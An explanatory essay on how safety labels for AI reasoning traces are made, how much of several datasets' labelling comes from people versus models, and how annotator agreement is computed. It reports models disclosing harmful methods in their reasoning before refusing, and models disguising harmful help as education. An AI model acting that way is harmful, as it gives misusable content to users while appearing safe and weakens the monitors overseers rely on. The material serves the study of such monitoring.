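# Safety labels in partly model-generated reasoning datasets: human annotation, agreement and audits

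## What a safety label on a reasoning trace is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. In the trace, the model breaks a problem into steps, tries approaches and backtracks after mistakes. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole output as y = y_CoT ⊕ y_ans, where ⊕ joins the answer to the end of the trace. Software can usually separate the two because open models put markers around the trace, and commercial services that return the trace put it in a separate field.

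A safety label is a recorded judgment that a piece of text is safe, unsafe or in between, or that it shows a given kind of harm, such as a privacy violation. Annotators make this judgment by applying an annotation guideline, the written rules on which text should get which label. Developers use large collections of labelled text to train and test safety classifiers (also called guard models or moderation tools), which predict a text's label so that a service can block unsafe text. They test a classifier by comparing its predictions with gold labels, the ones the dataset treats as correct. If a label is wrong, a classifier trained on it learns the mistake, and a test that uses it counts a correct prediction as an error.

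### One item, several labels

In an invented example, a user writes that a former partner has moved away and broken off contact, and asks how to find the new address. In its trace, the model first lists the kinds of public records that contain addresses and adds that relatives' social media posts sometimes help. It then writes that the former partner evidently does not want to be found, that this could be stalking, and that it should decline. In its answer, the model politely refuses and suggests talking to a mediator.

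Few annotators would dispute that the request is unsafe and the answer is safe, but the trace is harder to label. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset and a set of classifiers for reasoning traces, uses three levels. A trace is safe (0) if the model deals with a harmless request, rejects a harmful one or says something irrelevant. It is potentially harmful (0.5) if it gives partial or conceptual information that hints at a harmful method without the operational details. It is harmful (1) if it contains details someone could act on. The invented trace fits two of these descriptions, since the model rejects the request but also hints at a method. Li and colleagues instruct their model annotators, the language models that assign labels, to choose the level by what the trace discloses, whether or not the model that wrote it recognised the harm, so this trace gets 0.5.

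Other papers evaluate reasoning traces differently. *HarmThoughts* (2026) splits 1,018 traces into 56,931 sentences, about 56 per trace, and assigns each sentence one of 16 labels from harmful, safety-preserving and neutral groups. Under an evaluation prompt in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), the judge must predict from the trace whether the answer that follows will be harmful, and must not classify the trace itself.

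| What the annotator judges | Label for the invented item |
| --- | --- |
| The request | Unsafe |
| The trace, on three levels | Potentially harmful |
| The trace, as safe or unsafe only | Unsafe, if the guideline counts partial help |
| Each sentence of the trace | A mixture of harmful, neutral and safety-preserving |
| The answer the trace seems to be heading for | Safe |
| The answer itself | Safe |

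A dataset card that promises "labelled reasoning traces" could mean any of the four middle rows.

Real datasets contain items with an unsafe trace and a safe answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test set with separate labels for request, trace and answer, includes one about evading airport security, in which the model works through concealment methods and then refuses. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) includes another, in which the trace considers how to physically confront a neighbour and the answer discourages it. Jiang and colleagues measured how often this happens in DeepSeek's R1 family of models. On StrongReject, a set of requests that violate usage policies, 22.4% of responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer, which is nearly two fifths of all the unsafe traces. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get round safety training, the figure was 8.1%. A safe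 trace with an unsafe answer made up 1.7% of responses on StrongReject and 6.5% on WildJailbreak. Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier, assigned all of these labels, so the reliability of the figures depends on its accuracy.

### Where model output enters

A model can generate any of five parts of an item: the request, the trace, the answer, the label and the written justification for the label. The trace and the answer are expected to come from a model, since these datasets study how reasoning models behave, but the choice of model still matters. Wu and colleagues used "abliterated" versions, edited to suppress refusals, for half of their generating models so that the dataset would contain enough harmful output.

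A language model can write a request that looks like something a person typed. Language models wrote the WildJailbreak prompts, for example, using tactics learned from real conversations. Models can also assign the labels. In *TRACE*, three language models vote on each one. Labels often come with justifications. Each training item in *ReasoningShield* includes an analysis by a model annotator, and the classifier learns to reproduce both the analysis and the verdict. In the invented item, then, one model might have written the request, another the trace and the refusal, and a third the label "potentially harmful" with a paragraph defending it, before any person had read the item.

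The justification should be checked separately because it can be wrong even when the label is right. Wu and colleagues show this in a guard model called Octopus, which correctly marked a request, trace and answer as unsafe but cited the wrong passages as evidence. An annotator can make the same mistake. "Potentially harmful, because the model suggests mediation" would be a correct label with a useless reason, and anyone who counted only labels would miss the problem.

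### Agreement, fidelity and validity

Suppose three annotators label the invented trace under the guideline of Li and colleagues. The trace is long, so all three read only the last paragraph, where the model declines, and label the trace "safe". Raw agreement, the fraction of cases in which annotators chose the same label, is 100%. But all three are wrong, because the guideline requires them to count what the model disclosed before declining.

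Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. They explain that annotators can agree and still be wrong, because they may all misread the concept, share a flawed assumption or follow an unclear instruction in the same way. Most of the annotation managers they interviewed still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect it, though several knew that it does not imply correctness. Model annotators can also share a mistake. If three of them all treated a closing refusal as a sign of safety, they would unanimously mislabel every item of this kind.

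A label fails on fidelity when it differs from what a careful reader applying the guideline would decide, for example because the annotator skipped paragraphs of the trace. Adding annotators who also skip paragraphs will not reveal the error. Someone has to read the whole trace and apply the guideline, preferably without seeing the existing label.

If the guideline instead tells annotators to judge a trace by its conclusion, the same three people label the same trace "safe", and this time they apply the guideline correctly. Agreement and fidelity to the guideline are both perfect, but the label may still miss the harm, because a reader of the trace would learn something about how to find someone who is hiding. This is a question of validity. Harvey and colleagues use "validity" broadly to mean whether a measurement is correct, and contrast it with reliability, which is whether the measurement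 can be repeated. For safety labels, it helps to separate fidelity to the guideline from the validity of the guideline, because rereading the items can fix only the fidelity.

Low agreement can have different causes. Harvey and colleagues distinguish error, where an annotator did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions do not contain enough information to settle the label. If one annotator marks the invented trace 0 and another marks it 0.5 under a guideline with no rule for traces that end in refusal, neither has made a mistake. Retraining them would not help, but adding a rule for such traces to the guideline would.

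Researchers disagree about what that sentence should be. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that unsafe exploration in a trace is useful as long as the answer is safe. They say a model that works through the harmful reading of a request can better distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones that look similar, and so refuses fewer harmless users. They trained a small model with a capped reward for harmful reasoning and another reward for a safe answer. In their view, the invented trace is close to what a model should write. Two datasets could each have perfect agreement and fidelity and still give that trace opposite labels.

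The case for labeling traces depends partly on who reads them. Li and colleagues argue in part that labels matter because almost all providers show users full traces. That claim was already too strong in 2025, when OpenAI's o-series models hid their traces, as Jiang and colleagues note. It is weaker today, since Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive from Claude is a summary and never the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for people who run its open-weight models, warns that raw traces may contain harmful content and recommends showing end users a filtered summary. The argument that people will read unsafe traces is strongest for open models, because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes. For closed services, the case for trace labels has to rest more on monitoring, because an unsafe trace usually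 comes before an unsafe answer, as it did in the counts by Jiang and colleagues.

### Why labels on answers are not enough

Training classifiers on separately labelled traces is necessary only if classifiers built for answers work less well on traces. Li and colleagues tested whether they do in a pilot study before building their dataset. They took questions from four safety datasets, gave them to four commercial models (Grok 3, Doubao Seed 1.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7), and assembled 800 question–answer pairs and 800 question–trace pairs, about half of them unsafe. Three AI safety experts labelled every pair, and the majority vote set the final label. Existing moderation tools then classified the same pairs.

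The score is F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the tool flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 200 traces are unsafe, and a tool flags 40 traces, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.30, and F1 is 0.43, or 43 on the percentage scale. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot make up for missing most of the unsafe traces.

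Li and colleagues report the scores for three of the four models. Each cell below shows the F1 on answers first and the F1 on traces second.

| Moderation tool | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 1 | 36.4 → 13.0 | 37.0 → 15.9 | 42.1 → 6.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.9 → 11.3 | 39.0 → 37.3 | 48.5 → 36.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 → 13.1 | 29.7 → 29.5 | 56.9 → 44.4 |
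| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 → 23.0 | 34.9 → 18.9 | 44.7 → 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 → 21.4 | 65.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 → 3.5 | 43.6 → 37.1 | 57.9 → 52.3 |

Scores fall in all 18 comparisons, by about 16 points on average. The smallest fall is 0.2 points and the largest is 35.2, for Llama Guard 1 on Grok 3. An F1 of 6.9 means the tool caught roughly 4 in 100 of the unsafe traces.

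The tools also performed poorly on answers. When half the texts are unsafe, a program that flags everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 67%. Only WildGuard scored higher on answers, and only on Grok 3's. No tool scored higher on traces. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that these tools could identify unsafe answers, and better evidence that whatever they had learned transferred poorly to traces.

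Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the form of traces, which are long, full of second thoughts, and often end safely after an unsafe middle, as the invented one does. Length cannot fully explain the drop, because the Claude traces were short, with a median of 182 tokens (word fragments), and even among the shortest of them the tools caught only between 4% and 36% of the unsafe ones. On inspection, Claude had often framed a harmful request as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping the content that someone could misuse.

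Some of the drop may also come from the labeling guideline. Li and colleagues count potentially harmful traces as unsafe in their main tests, and about a third of the unsafe traces in the test set they later built fall in this in-between category. A tool built on a narrower definition of harm loses points on these traces even when it applies its own rules correctly. The same problem arises with answers, but half-disclosed methods are probably more common in traces.

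Newer measurements show a smaller gap. Wu and colleagues ran 18 guard models on *TRACE* and found an average F1 of 75.75 on requests, 70.53 on answers and 66.31 on traces. The best model on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.26 on them and 86.11 on answers. Four models scored slightly higher on traces than on answers, and at least three of them flag a lot of safe text. Better guard models explain only part of the change since the pilot, because Llama Guard 1 lost about 10 points in *TRACE*, compared with 21 to 35 in the pilot. The two studies also used different requests, generating models and sources of gold labels. In *TRACE*, the gold labels come mostly from models.

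The pilot's results also matter for studies that count unsafe traces with moderation tools. Kim and Kumar report that four open models rarely reason harmfully, but they used OpenAI's moderation tool, which reached an F1 of only 3.5 on Claude's traces in the pilot. Jiang and colleagues checked Llama Guard against human labels and found 88.2% accuracy on 272 responses, but they had first dropped the responses that people were unsure about, and they checked whole responses rather than traces alone. If the tools missed unsafe traces in these studies as they did in the pilot, both counts are too low.

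## How much of the data is human and how much is model-generated

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes its dataset, GuardZoo, as human-annotated. People decided the labels for 12,327 of its 32,460 conversations. For the other 20,133 (62%), the team accepted a label because three language models had agreed on it. The description is partly accurate, but readers have to calculate the share of human-decided labels from counts in the paper's account of its method.

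### How to count

The count starts with the five parts of an item (request, trace, answer, label and justification) and a record of which person or model produced each. The labels then give a number:

human-labelled share = labels that a person decided / all labels

People decided 12,327 of the 32,460 labels in GuardZoo, or 38%. A person decides a label by assigning it or by settling a disagreement between models. Checking a sample of model labels to estimate the error rate does not count, unless the corrections go back into the dataset. If a paper omits one of the numbers, the maximum share can often still be calculated.

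The human-labelled share of a dataset can depend on whether one counts items or labels. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuardMix, a dataset built for a classifier that identifies harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. The paper gives its size as 92,000 labelled examples, a total that adds 86,759 training items to 5,299 test labels. People labelled only the test set, so the human share of this mixed total is 5.8%. The share is 1.9% if one counts only items, because the test set has just 1,725 items, each with up to three labels. It is 3.2% if one counts only labels, because training items with a response also carry three labels.

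Training and test data also need separate figures for the share labeled by humans. For ReasoningShield, Li and colleagues had three people label all 2,200 test traces, while three models voted on labels for the 7,000 training traces and people settled a small remainder. Pooling the two sets gives a human share of roughly a quarter, which is far too low for the test set and far too high for the training set.

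### Who wrote the requests, traces and answers

Models write the traces and nearly all the answers, so the human-written text is mostly in the requests. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) is the widest survey of who writes those requests. It covers 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. People wrote 70 of them by hand, and in most cases they were the researchers who published the dataset. Another 26 used human-written templates, which a program filled in with different words to produce many similar prompts. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models.

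Language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5, generated all the prompts or multiple-choice questions in 21 of the 102 datasets published from 2023 onwards. Other datasets began as a small set written by experts, which a model then expanded. Röttger and colleagues describe a trend towards fully synthetic data, although such datasets are still a minority.

Their count records who wrote the prompts but not where the labels came from, so a dataset that they class as hand-written may still have labels from a model. The count is also two years old. It ended about two months before Jiang and colleagues released SafeChain, which they call the first safety training set with long reasoning traces, so the review describes the field just before such datasets appeared.

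In later datasets, and in those that later work builds on, people often wrote only a small share of the requests. SafeChain takes its requests from WildJailbreak's model-written prompts. In ReasoningShield's training set, 1,064 of the 7,000 requests come from Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions that an OpenAI model generated. WildGuardMix's training set includes 9,491 prompts that people wrote for earlier datasets and 1,888 from logs of real conversations with chatbots, which together make up 13% of the set. Nearly all the rest started as GPT-4 output, and the researchers disguised many of these prompts with jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations.

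Model-generated responses also depend on the instructions the model was given. For many items in WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues added a sentence to the request telling the model either to comply or to refuse. This gave them matched pairs of responses, which are useful for training, but the refusals may not resemble those a model writes without such an instruction. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had too few refusals because Mistral-7B-v0.1, the model that answered their prompts, complied with so many harmful ones. They had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 refusals using set strategies, such as offering other help or explaining the consequences.

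The effect could be larger for traces. *STAR-1* (2025) is a set of about 1,000 examples for training reasoning models to respond safely. The prompt used to generate its traces includes a safety policy and instructions to treat the policy as the model's own memory, cite the relevant parts while reasoning, and decide whether to refuse. These traces demonstrate how a model ought to reason, but they are poor evidence of how the same model reasons without the policy. Li and colleagues wanted to detect harm in ordinary traces, so they gave their models the requests and discarded only empty outputs. Recording the traces in both datasets only as "model-generated" would be accurate but would hide this difference, so the record should include the prompt.

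### Who decided the labels

The table applies the count to the datasets for which the papers give enough detail.

| Dataset | Requests | Traces or answers | Who decided the labels | Human-labelled share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoningShield, training (7,000 traces) | Earlier datasets | Four open models | Three models by vote; people where all three differed | About 3% (estimate); at most 38% |
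| ReasoningShield, test (2,200 traces) | Earlier datasets | Eight models | Three people by vote | 100% |
| *HarmThoughts* (56,931 sentences) | From ReasoningShield | From ReasoningShield | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | At most 1.2% |
| Chacón Menke and colleagues (52,473 sentences) | Two earlier test sets | Four open models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% |
| SafeChain (40,000 pairs) | WildJailbreak | A DeepSeek R1 model | Llama Guard, as a filter | 0% |
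| WildGuardMix, training (86,759 items) | 13% people, the rest models | Models | GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% |
| WildGuardMix, test (5,299 labels) | Models | Models | Three people by vote | 100% |
| Aegis 2.0 (34,248 items) | Earlier datasets | Two models | People for conversations; three models for many responses | At most 84% |
| GuardZoo (32,460 conversations) | Nine earlier datasets | Nine earlier datasets | Three models if unanimous, otherwise people | 38% |

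Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 7,000 labels in ReasoningShield's training set came from people, so the number has to be estimated. All three model annotators chose the same level for 4,358 traces and disagreed on the other 2,642. If two models agreed, their label was kept. People relabelled a trace only when each model had chosen a different one of the three levels. This happened for just under 3% of the pilot data, and at that rate people would have decided about 190 of the training labels. The upper limit is all 2,642 traces on which the models disagreed.

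GuardZoo also ended up with 38% of its items in dispute, but people labelled all of those items. The matching percentages are a coincidence, since the labelling tasks differed and Li and colleagues sampled their training set to balance the safety levels. Still, the comparison shows how much the human share of labels depends on the rule for accepting a model's label. With the same amount of disagreement, people provide perhaps 3% of the labels if the rule accepts a majority and 38% if it requires unanimity.

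Mo and colleagues used a strict unanimity rule, under which Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku had to agree both on whether a conversation was unsafe and on which of 15 categories of harm it contained. They argue that people are needed because models from different companies have different safety training and so judge borderline cases inconsistently. Sending the disputed cases to people uses human time where it seems most useful. But a conversation that all three models misjudge in the same way never reaches a person, and how often that happens depends on how independent the models' errors are.

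In *HarmThoughts*, people labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 56,931 sentences in the dataset, using sentences from the human-labelled set as examples. Human labels make up at most 1.2% of the released data, since Claude's labels may have replaced them. There is also no separate human-labelled test set, so a classifier that scores well on the held-out sentences has mostly learned to label them as Claude does.

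*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka, 2025) has no human labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each sentence up to three of 20 behaviour labels, such as "state legal concern" or "detail harmful method", for 66,620 labels in total. The researchers report no human check of these labels, but they did test whether the labels correlated with the harmfulness of the final answer. As expected, sentences labelled as detailing a harmful method were associated with answers 1.28 standard deviations more harmful, and those labelled as suggesting a safe alternative with answers 1.45 standard deviations less harmful.

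This support is weaker than it appears because another model supplied the harmfulness scores. Gemini's input also included the first five sentences of the answer when it labelled the trace, so the answer may have influenced the labels meant to predict it.

Chacón Menke and colleagues record provenance better than most. Every entry in their dataset has one field for the model that wrote the trace and another, called "judge", for the model that labelled it. If someone later relabels part of the data with a better model or with people, they can add the new labels beside the old ones without confusing the two.

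A dataset can have implied safety labels even if it has no column for them. To build SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues generated five responses to each request and kept the request only if Llama Guard rated all five as safe. Each of the 40,000 pairs is therefore implicitly labelled "safe" by Llama Guard. Requiring five safe ratings is stricter than requiring one, but it helps only against errors that vary between responses. If Llama Guard doesn't detect some kind of harm, it can rate all five responses as safe. People labelled 272 responses, but those labels were used only to choose Llama Guard over three other evaluators.

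The scoring prompt in *STAR-1* also produces labels that can be used to filter the data. A model uses it to rate the trace and the answer from 0 to 10, with low scores for harmful content and for reasoning that doesn't fit the answer. People may have checked the results, but neither this prompt nor the one for writing traces leaves a decision to a person.

People wrote the 9,491 prompts in the "annotator-written" part of WildGuardMix's training set, but GPT-4 labelled them, so the name can mislead readers about the labels. OpenAI's moderation tool labelled the prompts from real users. For another 3,501 items, Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write particular kinds of difficult responses, or took the matching prompts, and excluded these items from later filtering. The instructions for generating them seem to have fixed their labels in advance. People labelled a sample of 500 items, which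 is a useful check on GPT-4's work, but the other labels still don't come from people.

Cost explains much of the split between human and model labelling. Rao and colleagues paid annotators $4,305 in total for screening candidates, labelling the test set and checking 500 items. Claude labelled all 56,931 sentences of *HarmThoughts* for $22.38. Given that difference, it is reasonable to spend the human budget on test data, as ReasoningShield and WildGuardMix do, because a wrong label there distorts every later comparison.

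A model can influence even a test set labelled entirely by humans. After three people had voted on each item in the WildGuardMix test set, the researchers ran GPT-4 on the set and reread the items where its answer differed from the vote. People made the final decision, so the labels still count as 100% human. But because the labels are binary and the researchers reread only the disagreements, any label they changed at this stage was changed to GPT-4's answer. This check would have missed any mistake that GPT-4 and the annotators shared.

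The justifications are the least human part of the data. Models wrote all the analyses in ReasoningShield's training set, apparently including those for labels that people decided. When three models each chose a different level, a human expert picked the final one, and the dataset kept the analysis already written by the model that had chosen it. A classifier trained on such an item learns from a human label supported by a model's reasons. Li and colleagues also ran a "quality auditor" over the analyses, but this was another language model, prompted to look for repetition, garbled text and formatting errors and to ignore the substance.

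### What the papers mean by "human"

In its strongest sense, "human-annotated" means that several people labelled each item independently and their votes set the gold label. The test sets of ReasoningShield and WildGuardMix meet this standard. GuardZoo is human-annotated in a weaker sense, because people adjudicated only the items on which models disagreed. For those items, Mo and colleagues report using 20 to 30 trained annotators from a data company, a qualifying exam and daily spot checks. These measures provide no evidence about the quality of the 20,133 labels that no annotator decided.

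Aegis 2.0 is harder to classify. Ghosh and colleagues compare it with earlier datasets and mark its training set as human-labelled, but not that of WildGuardMix. They have good grounds for describing Aegis 2.0 this way, because 12 annotators produced 86,736 annotations, with at least three for each item. But at three per item, those annotations could cover at most 28,912 of the 34,248 items, or 84%. The remaining 5,336 items are close in number to the 5,200 refusals that Gemma-2-27B wrote, so people probably never labelled most of the refusals.

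The annotators also judged whole conversations, while a classifier needs separate labels for the request and the response. If the annotators had voted a conversation safe, Ghosh and colleagues labelled the response safe. If they had voted it unsafe, the response could still be a proper refusal of a harmful request, so a jury of three language models labelled it. Every "unsafe" label on a response in Aegis 2.0 therefore came from the jury, and the human votes only determined which responses the jury judged.

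The classifier performed substantially better on responses when the researchers trained it on the model jury's labels than when they copied the annotators' conversation labels onto the responses. A model's label for the response itself can be more useful than a human label made for a different piece of text. Readers of a "human-labelled" dataset therefore also need to know which text the annotators labelled.

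*HarmThoughts* describes its labels as generated by a language model, with "human validation" on a subset, which is an even looser term. People labelled the 691 sentences before Claude labelled the dataset, so they were not reviewing Claude's labels. The paper then compares how often each label occurs in the human-labelled and Claude-labelled sets. Similar frequencies are reassuring, but they would also result if Claude mislabelled many sentences and the errors cancelled out.

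Li and colleagues use "human-verified" for a test in which reviewers read analyses of 200 traces. The reviewers confirmed that 89.2% of the analyses of 120 risky traces pointed to evidence for the gold label. But the finished classifier wrote these analyses, so the test does not directly check the 7,000 in the training data. In a separate declaration, the researchers state that they reviewed and verified everything that language models generated or annotated for the paper. Taken literally, this covers every training label, but the declaration gives no procedure or number of corrections.

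"Human-in-the-loop" usually refers to an arrangement like the one for ReasoningShield's training set, which Li and colleagues call human–AI collaboration. "Human-in-the-loop" is accurate even if people decide only one label in a thousand.

### Labels inherited from other datasets

In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their material from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a team that reuses another dataset's text often also inherits decisions about that text, and its own count of labels may not include them.

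*HarmThoughts* takes its traces from the 4,358 in ReasoningShield's training set on which the three model annotators were unanimous. The team kept the 2,017 labelled "harmful" or "potentially harmful" and sampled 1,018 of them, and Claude then labelled the sentences. Claude's labels therefore rest on a selection made by three other models. Humans made no decisions at that stage, because they had relabelled only the traces to which the models gave three different labels, and the unanimous set excludes those.

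The dataset therefore cannot include a harmful trace that all three models took for safe, although such traces would be the most useful for finding out what model annotators miss. It also leaves out disputed traces, so its sentences may come from clearer cases than a monitor would meet in use. Safe traces wrongly labelled harmful can still be included. In 12 of the 1,018 traces, Claude found no sentence that carried out the harmful task, which may mean that the earlier label was too severe, that Claude missed something, or that the trace was a milder case.

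A label can also change meaning when one dataset inherits it from another. *HarmThoughts* reports a "compliance score" for the models that wrote the traces, with 1 point for a full jailbreak and 0.5 for a partial one. The scores total 901.5. The sample contains 785 traces labelled harmful and 233 labelled potentially harmful, and 785 + 0.5 × 233 = 901.5, so the scores are ReasoningShield's labels converted to points. But ReasoningShield's annotators judged only the traces, not the answers, so a model that reasoned through a harmful method and then refused would still get a full point for compliance.

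An appendix to the paper seems to build on this confusion. It looks at seven requests for which two models received different "output-level" judgments, 1 and 0.5. In two of the seven, the model with the safer judgment had the larger proportion of harmful sentences in its trace, and the team concludes that a safe output can hide unsafe reasoning. If these judgments are the inherited ones, however, the appendix compares two labels of the same trace, one for the whole trace and one built from its sentences. The mismatch would then show only that two sets of model annotators disagreed, and would provide no information about any output. The team's conclusion may well be true anyway, and other datasets contain clear cases of it.

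A model can also influence a dataset's labels indirectly. Ghosh and colleagues considered labelling the responses in Aegis 2.0 with WildGuard, the classifier that Rao and colleagues had trained on WildGuardMix, but its licence didn't allow this. They used a jury of models instead, choosing the combination of models and prompts whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. WildGuard had learned mainly from GPT-4's labels, so GPT-4 had some influence on which responses in Aegis 2.0 count as unsafe, although it labelled none of them. Choosing a jury for its agreement with WildGuard also favours models that share WildGuard's mistakes.

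Mo and colleagues replaced all the source labels in GuardZoo because the source datasets defined their categories differently. Half of its conversations come from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. The new labels follow a single guideline, which is a real improvement, but they don't always involve more human judgment than the old ones. GuardZoo took 18,628 conversations from Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which Ghosh and colleagues list as human-labelled, and 13,832 from its other six sources. Models alone decided 20,133 labels, so at least 6,301 of those must belong to conversations from the three human-labelled datasets. For some of these, a label that three models agreed on replaced one that people had assigned.

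## How agreement between annotators is calculated

Papers that rely on human labels usually report how often the annotators agreed, and many readers treat that number as a measure of label quality. But the number depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. For example, if two annotators each labeled 100 traces, three standard formulas could give 0.90, 0.23 and 0.89 for the same set of labels.

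### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

For two annotators, raw agreement is the simplest calculation:

P_o = items with matching labels / items that both annotators labelled

Suppose two annotators mark 100 traces as safe or unsafe. They both mark 45 as unsafe and another 45 as safe. They disagree on the remaining 10, and each annotator marks five of those as unsafe. Raw agreement is therefore 90 out of 100, or 0.90.

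Some of this agreement would occur even if neither of them read the traces. Each annotator used "unsafe" for half the items. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen "unsafe" for about 25 traces and "safe" for about 25, and so agreed on half. Cohen introduced kappa in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) to take this into account:

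κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e = Σ_k p_Ak × p_Bk

Here p_Ak is the share of items to which annotator A gave label k, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance, and negative for agreement below chance. It suits two annotators who give the same items unordered labels.

P_e comes from a model of how annotators would label if they weren't responding to the items, rather than from observation. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that the word "chance" can obscure this. Most of the differences between coefficients come from using different models.

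Cohen's model keeps the two annotators' label frequencies separate, so for the same level of agreement, kappa can oddly be higher when those frequencies differ. If two annotators agree on 70 of 100 traces and each marks 50 unsafe, kappa is 0.40. If they agree on 70 but one marks 60 unsafe and the other marks 40, kappa is 0.42. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools the frequencies and gives 0.40 in both cases.

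### More annotators, ordered labels and missing labels

Fleiss extended Scott's version to any fixed number of annotators in 1971. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, writes it as follows, with the same formula for κ as before:

P_o = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k r_ik (r_ik − 1) / (r (r − 1))

P_e = Σ_k p_k²

Each of the n items has r annotators, r_ik is the number of annotators who gave item i the label k, and p_k is the share of all labels that are k. The formula for raw agreement, P_o, counts the pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three annotators call a trace unsafe, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the trace scores 1/3. With three annotators and two labels, at least one pair always agrees, so raw agreement can't fall below 1/3.

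Both kappas treat every disagreement as equally bad. That is a poor fit for ReasoningShield's three levels, where calling a harmful trace "potentially harmful" is a smaller mistake than calling it "safe". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added a penalty for each kind of disagreement:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_jk o_jk) / (Σ w_jk e_jk)

The term o_jk is the share of items that one annotator labelled j and the other labelled k, and e_jk is the share expected by chance. The penalty w_jk is 0 when the two labels match. Researchers usually choose linear penalties, which grow in proportion to the distance between labels, or quadratic penalties, which grow with the square of that distance (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

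Suppose two annotators apply the three levels to 100 traces. Each labels 45 "safe", 25 "potentially harmful" and 30 "harmful", and they agree on 80. The table shows the result when all 20 disagreements are between neighbouring levels and when all 20 are between "safe" and "harmful".

| Coefficient | Neighbouring levels | "Safe" against "harmful" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.69 |
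| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Krippendorff's alpha covers all these cases and also works when some annotators skipped some items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between the labels that different annotators gave the same item. D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses a distance function that suits the type of label. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rate 12 items on a five-point scale, and seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the five points are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced quantities. The ratings are the same in all three cases, so alpha is hard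 to interpret unless the distance function is reported with it.

When two annotators label everything, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, though James equates them. Menzner and Leidner show that alpha is closer to the pooled version of kappa from Scott and Fleiss, differing by a small-sample correction that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

### When one label is rare

Suppose the same two annotators label 100 traces from ordinary use, where harm is rare. They agree that 2 traces are "unsafe" and 88 are "safe". They again disagree on 10, and each annotator marks 5 of those "unsafe", for a total of 7 each.

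| | Balanced set | Mostly safe set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both "unsafe" | 45 | 2 |
| Both "safe" | 45 | 88 |
| Split | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both sets, but kappa falls from 0.80 in the first to 0.23 in the second. In the second set, two annotators who each marked 93% of traces safe at random would agree on 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of them, so the observed 90% is only slightly better than chance.

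Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In a more extreme example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree that 118 people (94%) are positive, but one rates two of the remaining seven as negative and the other rates the other five as negative. Scott's pi is −0.03, which means they agreed slightly less than expected by chance. Gwet considers this absurd, and expects two such raters to have high reliability. A sceptic could reply that the raters never agreed on who was negative.

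Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the general formula and changes P_e. Gwet assumes that an annotator either knows the right label or guesses, and that agreement by chance happens only when at least one of them guesses. With two labels, a guess matches the other annotator's label half the time. The difficult part is estimating how often annotators guess, which Gwet does from how evenly they use the labels. If everyone guessed all the time, the labels would split about 50/50, so a lopsided split suggests that there was little guessing. If p is the share of labels that are "unsafe", the quantity 4p(1 − p) equals 1 at an even split and approaches 0 as one label takes over. Half of this is the chance agreement:

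P_e = 2p(1 − p)

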